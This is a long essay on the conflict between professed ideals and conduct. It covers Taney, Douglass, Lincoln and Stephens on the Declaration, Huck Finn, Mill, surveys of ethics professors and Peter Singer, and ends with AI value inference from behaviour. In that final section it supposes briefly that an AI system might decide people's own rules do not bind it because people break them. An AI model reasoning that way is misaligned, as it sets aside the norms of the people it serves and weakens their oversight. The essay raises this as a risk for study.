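The first premise is hard to deny, since enslaving someone takes away the liberty that the Declaration calls inalienable. Douglass, who had escaped slavery and become a leading abolitionist, would have agreed with Taney on this point. Five years before the ruling, Douglass told his audience in *What to the Slave is the Fourth of July?* that American politics and religion were "flagrantly inconsistent". Taney thought such an inconsistency too shameful to attribute to the founders, but Douglass saw it around him.

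The second premise is much weaker. People often act against standards they sincerely hold, and Taney's only reason for thinking the framers could not is their learning and sense of honour. Douglass recalls that when he was an enslaved child in Baltimore, he used to hear slave traders at night driving chained people past the house to the ships. In the morning his mistress would tell him that the custom was very wicked. By Taney's reasoning, a woman of good character in her position could not have meant it.

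Thomas Jefferson drafted the Declaration and owned slaves. In a 1786 letter, quoted in an editors' note to Douglass's address, he marvelled that a man could endure prison or death for his own liberty and then "inflict on his fellow men a bondage". He added that one hour of that bondage held more misery than ages of what the man had rebelled against. Jefferson was writing ten years after the Declaration, and about mankind rather than himself by name, so the letter doesn't prove what he had in mind in 1776. But he called enslaved people "fellow men" and described almost exactly the inconsistency that Taney thought impossible.

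George Washington, who presided over the convention that drafted the Constitution, owned or held claim to more than 300 slaves when he died. In his will, he asked that those he owned outright be freed after his wife's death. This suggests he had doubts about slavery, though he kept his slaves all his life.

Taney adds that if the framers had been so inconsistent, they would have received "universal rebuke" instead of the sympathy they hoped for. Some people did rebuke the colonists, including the English writer Samuel Johnson, who asked in 1775 why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from the drivers of slaves.

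A calculation with invented numbers shows how much Taney's argument depends on the second premise. Suppose an observer initially thinks a slaveholding signer was equally likely to have meant "all men" to include black people or to exclude them. If the signer meant to exclude them, he would certainly keep his slaves. If he meant to include them, there is an 80% chance that he would keep his slaves anyway, because they were worth a lot of money. Learning that he kept them raises the probability that he meant exclusion only from 50% to about 56%. Taney in effect replaces the 80% with zero, which makes exclusion certain.

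The second premise clears the framers of hypocrisy by supposing that they saw nothing wrong with slavery, which may not be charitable. Someone could reasonably think better of a man who enslaved people knowing it was wrong than of one who saw nothing wrong with it, because he might be persuaded to stop. Someone could also reasonably think worse of him, because he had no excuse.

### Which practice Taney chose

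Taney also had evidence that didn't depend on the framers' honour. He quoted colonial laws from Maryland and Massachusetts that punished marriage between black and white people, and called them a "faithful index" to how people felt. He also pointed to two clauses of the Constitution, one that let states import slaves until 1808 and another that required them to return escaped slaves. He inferred from such laws that white people universally believed in black inferiority and that nobody thought of disputing it.

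Benjamin Curtis, one of the two dissenting judges, showed that the practice had been more mixed. In five of the thirteen original states, free black men could vote when the Constitution was ratified, so they were among the people who established it. Massachusetts, whose marriage law Taney quoted, was one of the five. Curtis also described a June 1778 vote in Congress on the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that came before the Constitution. A draft article gave the privileges of citizens to "free inhabitants" of the states. South Carolina's delegates moved to insert "white" and lost by eight states to two, with one divided.

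These facts are especially damaging to the ruling because Taney himself agreed that every class of people whom the states recognised as citizens when they adopted the Constitution became citizens of the United States. If free black voters were citizens of those five states, they met his condition. John McLean, the other dissenter, thought that states had recognised black people as citizens by letting them vote. A defender of the ruling could reply that a state may let people vote without regarding them as citizens, but McLean's reading seems more natural.

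Curtis's evidence is about free people, so it doesn't show that the framers meant the Declaration to condemn slavery. A delegate could have opposed the word "white" and still thought it right to own slaves. But Taney had claimed that nobody doubted black inferiority, and a few clear exceptions are enough to refute that. He had inferred the meaning of an ideal from practice, looking mainly at the practices that supported his conclusion.

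The clause about escaped slaves is better evidence for Taney, since the framers were promising to help slaveholders. Yet the words "slave" and "slavery" appear nowhere in the original Constitution. McLean pointed out that its drafters called slaves "persons", and that James Madison had been anxious to avoid any suggestion that people could be property. The wording doesn't make the clause harmless, but it is easier to explain if the framers protected slavery while feeling ashamed of it than if they thought it as ordinary as Taney claimed.

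### Lincoln's standard for the future

Lincoln, then a lawyer and Republican politician in Illinois, answered the ruling on 26 June 1857 in *Speech at Springfield, Illinois*. He was also replying to Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator who had defended the decision there two weeks earlier. Douglas had said that nobody could "vindicate the character, motives and conduct" of the signers unless they had meant only white people. He said they had meant that British subjects in America were equal to British subjects in Britain. Douglas says more openly than Taney that he prefers the narrow reading because it protects the signers' reputation, but that reason is not evidence of what they meant.

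Lincoln argued that this reading excluded far too many people, including the French and the Germans, who had never been British subjects. He asked his listeners, who were about to celebrate the Fourth of July, to read the Declaration aloud with Douglas's meaning put in, so that only British subjects "eighty-one years ago" were created equal.

Lincoln also objected to inferring what the framers meant from what they did. As he understood Taney and Douglas, they argued that the framers could not have meant to include black people because the framers did not at once make them equal to white people. Lincoln replied that the framers had never made all white people equal to one another either, so the same reasoning would exclude many white people as well.

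This is a good reply to the argument as Lincoln states it, but Taney could answer that nobody owned a poor white farmer, even though he had fewer advantages than a rich one. The framers' treatment of slaves conflicted with the right to liberty much more directly than their treatment of poor white people did. So Lincoln still needed to explain how someone could sincerely declare a right while violating it so badly.

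He said the framers meant to declare the right at once and enforce it later, "as fast as circumstances should permit". In his view, they set up a "standard maxim for free society", which people would keep working towards and approach more closely, even if they never reached it. They meant that people had the same rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, not that they were equal in everything, such as intellect or size. On this account, the gap between the Declaration and slavery is no reason to read the words more narrowly, because the framers knew about the gap when they wrote them.

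One piece of Lincoln's evidence for this seems doubtful. He said the statement about equality was of "no practical use" in separating from Britain, so the framers must have included it for the future. But the Declaration moves from the equal rights of men to the claim that governments get their powers from the consent of the governed, which is a reason for rejecting a king. The statement could therefore have been useful in 1776 even if nobody was thinking about later generations.

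Lincoln also excused the framers too easily. He said they had no power to give everyone equality immediately. That is plausible for the country as a whole, but he also said that masters in those days could free their slaves whenever they liked. If he was right, a signer who owned slaves could have freed them without waiting for anyone else.

If people may approach a standard slowly, they can also use that as an excuse not to approach it at all. By Lincoln's account, the country had been moving away from the Declaration's ideal. New Jersey and North Carolina had taken the vote from free black men, New York had greatly restricted it, and he knew of no state that had newly granted it. States had also made it much harder to free slaves. An ideal based on the practice of 1857 would therefore have been narrower than one based on the practice of 1787. McLean thought leading men in both the South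 and the North had expected slavery to die out, until growing cotton and sugar made slave labour more valuable.

Someone can keep an ideal and defend it well without seeing everything it requires. Lincoln applied the Declaration's ideal of equality less widely than many readers would now. He said that a black woman had an equal right to eat the bread she earned but was "in some respects" not his equal. He also favoured separating the races by sending black people to Africa.

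### Douglass's demand for change now

Douglass gave his address in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852, to between 500 and 600 people, after a minister had read the Declaration aloud. He called its principles "saving principles" and urged his listeners to stand by them everywhere and "at whatever cost". Then he told them that the holiday was theirs, not his, because they did not share with him the liberty it celebrated.

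Much of the speech consists of accusations of hypocrisy. Americans had fought over a threepenny tax on tea, but took the last farthing from black labourers. They welcomed refugees from oppression abroad, but hunted people who fled it at home. Their government treated the foreign slave trade as piracy, while traders who sold people from one state to another remained respectable.

A defender of slavery could have answered these accusations by rejecting the Declaration's principles. Douglass said he didn't need to argue against slavery, but did so anyway. Virginia could put a black man to death for seventy-two crimes, but a white man for only two of them. Douglass pointed out that legislators would not punish slaves for crimes unless they thought slaves were morally responsible. He also noted that Southern states forbade people to teach slaves to read, and that nobody makes such laws about cattle.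 He added that every man alive knew slavery was wrong for himself.

Taney and Douglass both used oppressive laws as evidence of what the lawmakers believed. Taney concluded from the marriage laws that white people did not count black people among the "men" of the Declaration, while Douglass concluded from the criminal laws that slaveholders knew their slaves were men. Douglass's inference seems stronger. Legislators can despise people they know to be human, so contempt is poor evidence that they thought otherwise. But they would have no reason to ban teaching slaves to read unless they believed slaves could learn.

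Douglass called the framers brave and great men, though he noted that he did not see them from the most favourable position. His praise depended on their not having deliberately protected slavery in the Constitution, which he said would have made them the worst impostors in history. He thought the accusation that they had done so was a slander, and claimed that a plain reading of the Constitution would not turn up a single clause in favour of slavery.

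That is difficult to believe, given the clause about escaped slaves. Douglass also seems to reason a little like Taney, since he relies partly on the framers' honesty to decide what they meant. He has other arguments, such as that a document meant to establish slaveholding would surely mention it. Still, people on either side can be tempted to interpret a document in whatever way makes its writers look consistent. Taney did so by narrowing the Declaration to fit slavery, and Douglass by reading the Constitution to fit the Declaration. If Douglass was wrong, he thought too well of the framers, but he kept the principle by which others could criticise them.

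Lincoln and Douglass both kept the ideal, but Lincoln excused the founders for a delay he thought they could not avoid, while Douglass's praise depended on their not having chosen to protect slavery. Douglass was also less patient with his own generation. He told his listeners they had no right to use their fathers' fame to cover their own idleness. He still held the ideal after the Supreme Court's ruling. In a speech on the ruling in May 1857, which appears in *Two Speeches by Frederick Douglass*, he again reminded Americans that their fathers had called the right to liberty self-evident.

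### Stephens's rejection of the ideal

By March 1861, seven Southern states had left the Union and formed the Confederacy. In the *Corner Stone Speech*, Stephens explained to a crowd in Savannah, Georgia, how the Confederate constitution differed from the U.S. Constitution. The surviving text is a sketch by a newspaper reporter, who admitted it was imperfect, but its main argument is clear.

Stephens said that Jefferson and most of the leading statesmen of his time had thought slavery "wrong in principle, socially, morally, and politically". He said they expected it to disappear somehow, although they protected it in the Constitution while it lasted. His account is close to Lincoln's and McLean's and contradicts Taney's second premise. It is more striking because Stephens disagreed with the views he attributed to the framers. But he was born in 1812, so he was not a witness, and he had a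 reason to exaggerate how much the framers had disagreed with him, because he wanted to present the Confederacy as the first government founded on a new truth.

He then said that the framers' ideas were "fundamentally wrong" because they assumed that the races were equal. The Confederacy rested on the opposite idea, that black people were naturally inferior and that slavery was their proper condition. He granted that the abolitionists would be right to demand equal rights if the races were equal, but he thought their argument failed because it started from a false premise.

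Even if that premise had been false, it would not have followed that slavery was permissible. Lincoln had already given a different argument against slavery, that the right to liberty doesn't depend on being equal in intellect or similar traits.

Stephens also had little support for his claim. He appealed to the Creator, the biblical curse on Canaan and the South's experience, and he predicted that people would come to accept his view as they had accepted William Harvey's discovery that the blood circulates. But Harvey had evidence, and an unpopular claim isn't more likely to be true because other unpopular claims turned out to be true. There was also evidence against Stephens's claim, such as the black lawyers, doctors, editors and teachers Douglass had listed in 1852. The claim also served the interests of slaveholders.

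| | Did the framers' ideal cover black people? | Is slavery wrong? | What should change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taney | No | Not for the court to decide | How people read the words |
| Stephens | In effect, yes | No | The ideal |
| Lincoln | Yes | Yes | The practice, over time |
| Douglass | Yes | Yes | The practice, immediately |

Stephens did remove the contradiction. The Confederacy professed that black people should be slaves and it enslaved them, so Douglass could not have accused it of hypocrisy as he accused the United States. Being more consistent made it no better for the people it enslaved.

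### What the framers meant and what is right

Suppose someone had found a letter in 1857, signed by every framer, saying that "all men" meant white men. Taney would have been right about the history, and Lincoln would have had to stop crediting the framers with a wider principle. But slavery would have been just as wrong. Lincoln could have adopted the wider principle as an improvement on theirs, and everything Douglass said about the humanity of slaves would still have been true. If the framers had instead written that they meant everyone, Stephens would not have changed his mind, because he already believed they meant something like that and thought they were mistaken.

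The fifty-six men who signed the Declaration may not all have meant the same thing by it. Some probably thought only of white men, and some, like Jefferson, may have known that they were violating the principle. Others may have accepted the general words without considering slaves. So Taney was wrong to say that nobody had any doubts, but Lincoln had no better evidence for saying that everyone at the time thought the Declaration included all people.

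What the framers had meant still mattered in practice. Scott lost his case partly because of what Taney thought they had meant. Douglass could tell his listeners that they had "already declared" a man's right to liberty, which is easier than persuading people of a principle they have never accepted. If his listeners had adopted Taney's reading, Douglass would have lost that advantage, though not his other arguments. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, made people born in the United States citizens regardless of race. It overturned Taney's ruling on citizenship but did not settle what the framers had meant in 1776.

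Taney's mistake is easy to make because listeners are often right to assume that a speaker is consistent. When a host says at dinner that everyone has arrived, her guests understand her to mean everyone she invited. But when a speaker's ideal conflicts with their conduct, assuming consistency rules out that they are failing to live up to the ideal. The woman's claim that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat would then mean that it is wrong except when she does it. An interpreter who suspects an unstated exception therefore needs evidence for it other than the violations.

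This does not mean that an ideal should always prevail over practice. Stephens's doctrine was a stated ideal too. A Confederate official might have sincerely professed it but been unable to bring himself to stop his daughter teaching an enslaved boy to read. If he treated the doctrine as Lincoln treated the Declaration, as a standard to work towards even when he fell short of it, he would try harder to stop the lessons.

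## When practice corrects the ideal

Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's novel, is in much the same position as that official. He grew up in rural Missouri when slavery was legal there and has never thought to question it. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses what happens as they approach the place where Jim will be legally free.

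Huck realises that he is helping Jim leave Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. Then Jim says he will steal his own children if he can't buy them, which horrifies Huck. Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels better. But as he sets off, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck begins to feel sick. Two men hunting runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth but can't, so he says the man is white. He then thinks badly of himself for being too weak to do right.

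Huck sincerely believes he ought to turn Jim in, but fails to do so through weakness of will. His conduct is much better than his ideal. Urging him to practise what he preached would mean urging him to send Jim back into slavery.

Bennett describes this as a conflict between Huck's moral principles and his sympathy, by which he means fellow-feeling of every kind. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck never argues to himself that nobody can own a person, or that he owes Jim something as a friend. Bennett's division seems a little too neat, because Huck also worries about being mean to "poor Miss Watson", and reluctance to bring misfortune on someone is sympathy by Bennett's definition. Huck probably feels sympathy for both of them, but more for Jim.

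### Himmler's principles

Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps as head of the SS, lived by his principles. In a speech to SS generals, he praised men who had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had still "remained decent fellows". Bennett takes him to mean that it is glorious to keep one's sympathies while acting against them. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in his mind.

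Himmler may have been flattering himself and his audience, and his sympathies were narrow. In the same speech, he said that what happened to a Russian or a Czech did not interest him in the slightest. But if Bennett is right that Himmler sincerely held his principles and felt some pity, then pity was the better guide, and millions would have lived if he had followed it instead of his principles. If we judged people only by how well their conduct matched their ideals, we would rank Himmler above Huck.

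Bennett concludes that people should be willing to revise their principles in response to their sympathies. He thinks something like this happened to the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In one poem, Owen describes a man choking to death in a gas attack, and says that anyone who had seen it would stop telling children that it is sweet and right to die for one's country. In the terms of reflective equilibrium, Owen formed a new judgment because of what he saw, and changed his principle to fit it.

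Huck draws a different conclusion. Since he feels bad whether he does right or wrong, he decides to stop bothering about morality and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this is a mistake even for someone as kind as Huck, because principles can keep people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or thinking only of themselves. The end of the novel seems to support Bennett. Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate plan to free Jim from a hut, and the plan keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary. Huck is still fond of Jim, but he has no principle that would make him refuse to take part.

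### When the feeling is worse than the principle

Bennett says he does not give his sympathies "a blank cheque in advance". A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor may want to hold him close and keep the doctor away, but doing so could be wrong. Bennett also thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw terrible things in it should not have let his pity turn him into a pacifist.

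In these examples the feeling is kind but shortsighted. Feelings can also be cruel, and a doctrine can make them so. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, held that sinners deserve to suffer in hell forever, and that the saints in heaven will watch this suffering without pity and enjoy their own happiness more for seeing it. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life, in which case it could hardly have corrected his theology.

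Habits are no more reliable. Suppose another Missouri boy has read Frederick Douglass and become convinced that slavery is wrong. When the two men question him, he points to the raft without thinking, because he has always obeyed white men with guns. Like Huck, he fails to do what he believes is right and may feel miserable afterwards. Neither boy can tell from his failure alone whether to change his ideal or his conduct. Huck's case shows that conduct can be better than an ideal, but not how often this happens.

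In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly suggests a way to distinguish the two boys. She thinks Huck deserves more credit than he gets on the common view that he was merely lucky his feelings led him to do the right thing. The reply *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) reads Bennett as treating such a victory of sympathy as also a victory of irrationality over reason. On Arpaly's account, Huck has spent a long time with Jim and has noticed his hopes, his fears and his affection for his family. He has come to see that Jim is a person like himself, though he never puts it into words, and this is largely why he can't betray him. So he is responding to what makes the betrayal wrong, although he doesn't know that this is what makes it wrong. A boy who kept quiet because strangers frightened him would have protected Jim just as well, but he would deserve no credit for it.

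Arpaly's account of why someone deserves praise also suggests what to look for when someone violates an ideal. The woman buys sausages because she likes the taste, which has no bearing on whether the pigs' suffering matters. A slaughterhouse worker who has always believed that pigs don't matter might find that he can't stun one that is plainly terrified. He may be responding to its fear, which does bear on whether his belief is true, so his lapse is a better reason to reconsider an ideal than hers is.

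This can't settle a dispute by itself, because people who disagree about the ideal may also disagree about which facts are relevant to it. A slaveholder would say that Jim's affection for his children is irrelevant to whether Huck should return him. But he would at least have to explain why, which is harder than calling Huck weak.

### Ideals as experiments

Huck never tests his principle fairly, because he drops it along with the rest of morality. People can also find out what an ideal is like by seriously trying to live by it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for different "experiments of living", so that people could learn the worth of different ways of life in practice, as long as they did not injure others.

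Mill had been the subject of such an experiment himself. His father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that the goal of action is the greatest happiness and that pleasures differ only in quantity. Mill's *Autobiography* (1873) describes the crisis that followed, which began in 1826, when he was twenty. *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, quotes him asking himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at that instant. He realised that he would not, and wrote that "the whole foundation on which my life was constructed fell down."

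The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats this breakdown as evidence against Bentham's theory. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, summarises her 1991 paper, in which Mill's life is a "valid test of a conception of the good". On her account, a person must find such a conception compelling as a way of understanding herself, and it must explain why she is in crisis and how she can recover. Bentham's theory failed Mill in both respects, since he no longer cared about the goals it gave him and it offered no remedy. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* similarly argues that Mill had discovered it was psychologically impossible to live by Bentham's view of pleasure. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that cultivating one's character and feelings is essential to a good life.

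A single breakdown is weak evidence, though. Mill had an extraordinarily demanding childhood, and a young man raised just as strictly on another philosophy might also have collapsed. Anderson's second requirement helps, because it also matters whether the theory could make sense of his breakdown and whether a rival did better. But people recover from depression for many reasons, and Mill may have happened to read Wordsworth at the right time.

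A defender of Bentham could also say that a theory of what is good need not be good for the people who believe it. Perhaps happiness is all that matters, but people who think about it constantly become unhappy. Mill accepted something like this. He still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but he revised how he had been taught to pursue it, because he decided that people reach it only by aiming at something else.

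One reader of Schliesser's post objected more generally that trial and error can show which means work only after people have agreed on what they are trying to achieve, and that no experiment can tell them what that should be. This is right in the sense that misery doesn't logically refute a theory. But people often don't know what they would find worthwhile until they have tried it. Mill, for example, had wrongly expected the success of his reforms to delight him.

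### Who judges the results

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the American philosopher John Dewey thought people should test all their value judgments by acting on them and seeing whether the results are satisfactory. This test leaves open who has to be satisfied, since many slaveholders considered the results of slavery excellent.

Schliesser's main example is Robert Owen, an industrialist who later became a famous socialist. Owen ran the village of New Lanark as what he called an experiment. He housed and educated his workers and postponed child labour, expecting them to become more productive, and the business made him a lot of money. He concluded that his principles applied "to all times, persons, and circumstances". But Schliesser notes that Owen did not share his data, and that he taught the villagers his principles from a very early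 age. Because of this teaching, their approval, if they gave it, would have been poor evidence that the principles were right.

Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results. Her example is the abolition of slavery, after which Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried out systems of free labour. She argues that freed people's disputes over the terms were critical in shaping how those societies understood freedom. If only the former slaveholders had judged the results, they might have counted the experiment as a failure whenever a plantation produced less sugar.

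### Which failures count

If an ideal harms the people who follow it, that is a reason to reconsider it. Suppose the woman gives up all meat and, despite good advice and a careful diet, becomes seriously ill. She has learned something new about her rule and could reasonably narrow it. If she only misses sausages, or finds that lentils take longer to cook, she has learned almost nothing, because she already knew that giving up meat would involve some sacrifice.

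Harm to the person who follows an ideal doesn't always count decisively against it. An accountant who reports a fraud may lose her job and become depressed, but honesty may still have been right, since its main purpose was to protect the people whose money her employer was stealing. The harm counts for more when it defeats the ideal's own purpose. A philosophy that aims at happiness has a serious problem if living by it makes people miserable. Harm to others matters too. Following Huck's principle would have done him very little harm, but it would have sent Jim back into slavery.

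The evidence also has to come from people who have made an honest attempt. This requirement is weaker than the one for the impracticability form of tu quoque, since an ideal can be possible to live by and still turn out badly. But a woman who has eaten sausages all along can't report that going without meat made her ill, because she hasn't tried it.

### What ethics professors profess and do

If thinking hard about ethics led people to revise their ideals to fit their habits, ethics professors should be unusually comfortable with what they already do. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, published the survey that first showed ethicists condemning meat more often than their colleagues. They sent it in early 2009 to 980 professors at universities in five US states, and 573 replied. The professors first rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally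 bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own conduct. The table gives the main results on meat and charity. The average donations come from Schwitzgebel's *Cheeseburger ethics*.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they ate no mammal meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
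| Rated giving 10% of income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income a professor should give | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Average share of income given in 2008 | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The differences in what professors had eaten at their last evening meal could have been due to chance. But the ethicists reported somewhat fewer meals with meat per week than professors outside philosophy, 4.1 compared with 5.3, and were about twice as likely to say they ate none. Respondents may have understated how much meat they ate. Among people who said they ate mammal meat once a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when at most about 14% would have if their answers were accurate. The three groups seem to have understated their consumption to a similar degree, however, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

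Schwitzgebel and Rust also compared each group's views on eating meat with what its members reported eating at dinner. Of the ethicists who rated regularly eating mammals as bad, 27% reported eating mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. So about one ethicist in six condemned the practice but reported eating mammal meat at their last dinner. At least a third of the ethicists must have condemned regularly eating mammals while eating them at least occasionally, since 60% condemned it and only 27% said they never ate mammals. Some of these ethicists may see no conflict because they eat mammals only rarely, perhaps twice a year.

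For charity, the gap between what ethicists recommended and what they gave was three percentage points of income, the widest of the three groups. The correlation between the two was also weakest for ethicists, at 0.33, compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy. To avoid relying on self-reports, the researchers promised half the professors that they would give $10 to charity for a completed survey. The ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without the offer. The offer is a poor test of generosity, because someone who gives thousands of dollars a year could easily ignore it.

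Ethicists sometimes showed a stronger link between belief and conduct than professors outside philosophy did. Among professors whose voting records the researchers could check, the correlation between how highly they thought of voting and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists and close to zero for professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2016), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, conclude that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the attitudes they express.

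One of several explanations the researchers considered was "rationalization", in which people who reflect change their principles to fit what they do. The results on meat don't fit this explanation well, since the group that presumably thought most about eating animals was also the strictest about it. They fit better with the idea that reflection changes what people believe but not what they do. But ethicists may have been different from the start, because people who worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

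The results may not hold everywhere either. *Why do ethicists eat their greens?* (Sneddon, 2020) discusses a 2019 replication among German-speaking professors. The replication found almost the same pattern, except that ethicists were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian. As far as the survey could show, the ethicists who kept eating meat had not tested the ideal and found it harmful.

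### What people miss by not living their views

Schwitzgebel thinks that his imaginary professor with the cheeseburger is missing something as a philosopher, because people who try to practise strict honesty or Buddhist detachment come to understand it in a way they can't easily do by thinking about it. He argues more specifically that abstract principles have little content until people apply them to examples. Everyone can agree to treat others as moral equals and still not know whether keeping their salaries or buying an expensive dessert would violate that principle. People who try to live by the principle have to answer such questions, which they could leave open if they only taught it.

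The professor can reply that her students can check her argument even though she eats meat, and that she can learn from other people's attempts to live by its conclusion. She would learn more about whether a vegetarian diet makes people ill from medical studies of thousands of vegetarians than from trying the diet herself for a month.

Living by a view can also distort a person's judgment of it. Someone who has gone without meat for twenty years doesn't want to hear that it was pointless, just as someone who loves cheeseburgers doesn't want to hear that eating them is wrong. So it seems best for people who live by an ideal to examine it together with people who don't. Schwitzgebel's argument is most convincing where a principle is vague or its effects are hard to imagine in advance. It does little to support the claim that a philosopher who fails to live by a principle must have argued for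 it badly.

### Peter Singer's mother

Peter Singer, whose arguments the imaginary professor teaches, has faced this accusation himself. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On this principle, most well-off people should give far more to strangers than they do. He has also argued that killing a being is less seriously wrong if it is not aware of itself as existing over time.

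In 1999, Michael Specter reported in the *New Yorker* that Singer and his sister were paying for carers for their mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer admitted that this was probably not the best use of his money, and said such questions were perhaps harder than he had thought, because it was different when it was your own mother. The following year, Peter Berkowitz argued in the *New Republic* that the episode was a rebuke to the whole discipline of practical ethics. Other critics said it refuted Singer's ethics.

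Critics sometimes confused Singer's view about killing with his principle about giving. Paying for his mother's care doesn't conflict with the view about killing, since a person can think it is sometimes permissible to end a life without thinking it wrong to look after someone. It does appear to conflict with the principle about giving, because the same money could have helped many more people elsewhere. But even this conflict is less clear than it looks, because Singer did not make the decisions alone, and he later said that his mother might no longer have been alive if they had been up to him.

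If he did violate the principle about giving, though, that would be some evidence that it is hard to live by, even for someone who has defended it for decades. It might also be evidence that he did not fully accept it. But he called the spending a poor use of money by his own standard, as someone who accepted the principle and fell short of it would, and he did not claim an exception for himself that he would deny to others.

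His remark that it was different when it was his own mother is the critics' best evidence. He may have discovered something his theory had left out, such as a duty to one's parents that doesn't depend on doing the most good. In that case he resembles Huck, and if he had thought it over calmly and concluded that he was right to pay for the carers, he would have had a reason to revise his principle. But his spending is also consistent with his having acted out of love for his mother while still judging that strangers had the stronger claim on the money. In that case he resembles the mother who keeps the doctor away from her child.

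Critics who believe in special duties to parents can argue for them without mentioning Singer, by asking readers to imagine having a mother with dementia and having to choose between paying for her care and saving strangers. If most people still thought, after careful reflection, that they ought to look after her, that would count against Singer's principle whatever he did himself. If he had sent all the money to famine relief, the critics would probably have thought worse of him, but they would have had the same objection to his principle.

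## AI systems that take conduct for values

An AI system given only Peter Singer's bank statements would find the payments to his mother's carers, and might conclude that he had never believed in his principle about giving. Systems can make this mistake through training or through argument. If engineers train a system on people's choices, it may come to pursue whatever goal best explains those choices, even though nobody claimed that conduct reveals values. A system that can reason in words might also notice that people break their own rules, and conclude that the rules are not their real values or do not bind the system. People can check the premises of that argument, but a goal absorbed in training may never be put into words.

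### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

Since nobody behaves perfectly consistently, most versions assume that people usually pick what they value more but sometimes slip. In the standard noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of the option's value divided by a noise parameter. A higher noise parameter makes choices more random.

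Suppose an office worker says she wants to stop snacking, but takes a biscuit on 8 of the 10 afternoons when a colleague offers her one. With a noise parameter of 1, the model gives:

value of snacking − value of not snacking = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

So the model infers that she values snacking more than not snacking, by 1.39 units. Doubling the noise parameter would double this number but would not make it negative. The calculation doesn't include what she says about wanting to stop. The model allows for mistakes, but it counts the two afternoons when she refused the biscuit as the mistakes.

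An engineer could add a term *b* for temptation, which makes the person more likely to take the biscuit without making her value it more. The value of snacking and *b* must then add up to 1.39, so the inferred value is 1.39 − *b*.

| Temptation (*b*) | Inferred value of snacking | What she wants, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | To snack |
| 1 | 0.39 | To snack, but only slightly |
| 2 | −0.61 | To stop |
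| 3 | −1.61 | To stop, quite strongly |

The sign flips when *b* exceeds 1.39, and we can't tell from the ten afternoons whether it does. A thousand afternoons wouldn't help, because taking 800 biscuits out of 1,000 gives the same equation with the same two unknowns.

Watching her choose when she is less tempted would help. Suppose she also orders the office food a week in advance, and includes biscuits for herself in only 3 weeks out of 10. If temptation has no effect a week ahead, the value of snacking is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and *b* is about 2.23. But this assumes that her order shows what she values. If her colleagues can see the order form, she may be ordering fruit to impress them, in which case the biscuit she takes in the afternoon is better evidence of what she values.

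People's choices often change this way as the moment gets closer. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example that people would pay more to avoid a delay from today to tomorrow than to avoid a one-day delay a year from now. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining and exercising is worth 1 to it, staying away is worth 0, and joining but going home is worth −1. At first it prefers to join and exercise, but its preferences are inconsistent over time, so it may not follow through. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an AI adviser could help people correct such inconsistencies. To do that, the adviser would have to know whether the plan or the later choice was the mistake, which it can't tell from the reversal alone.

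### Why simpler explanations do not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that this problem extends beyond temptation. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents her goals, and a "planner", which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with the right planner, because one possible planner ignores her goals and always produces what she does.

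That planner looks like a cheat, and scientists usually deal with such cheats by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The office worker has no goals, and simply behaves as she does.
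- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and always does what she least wants to do.

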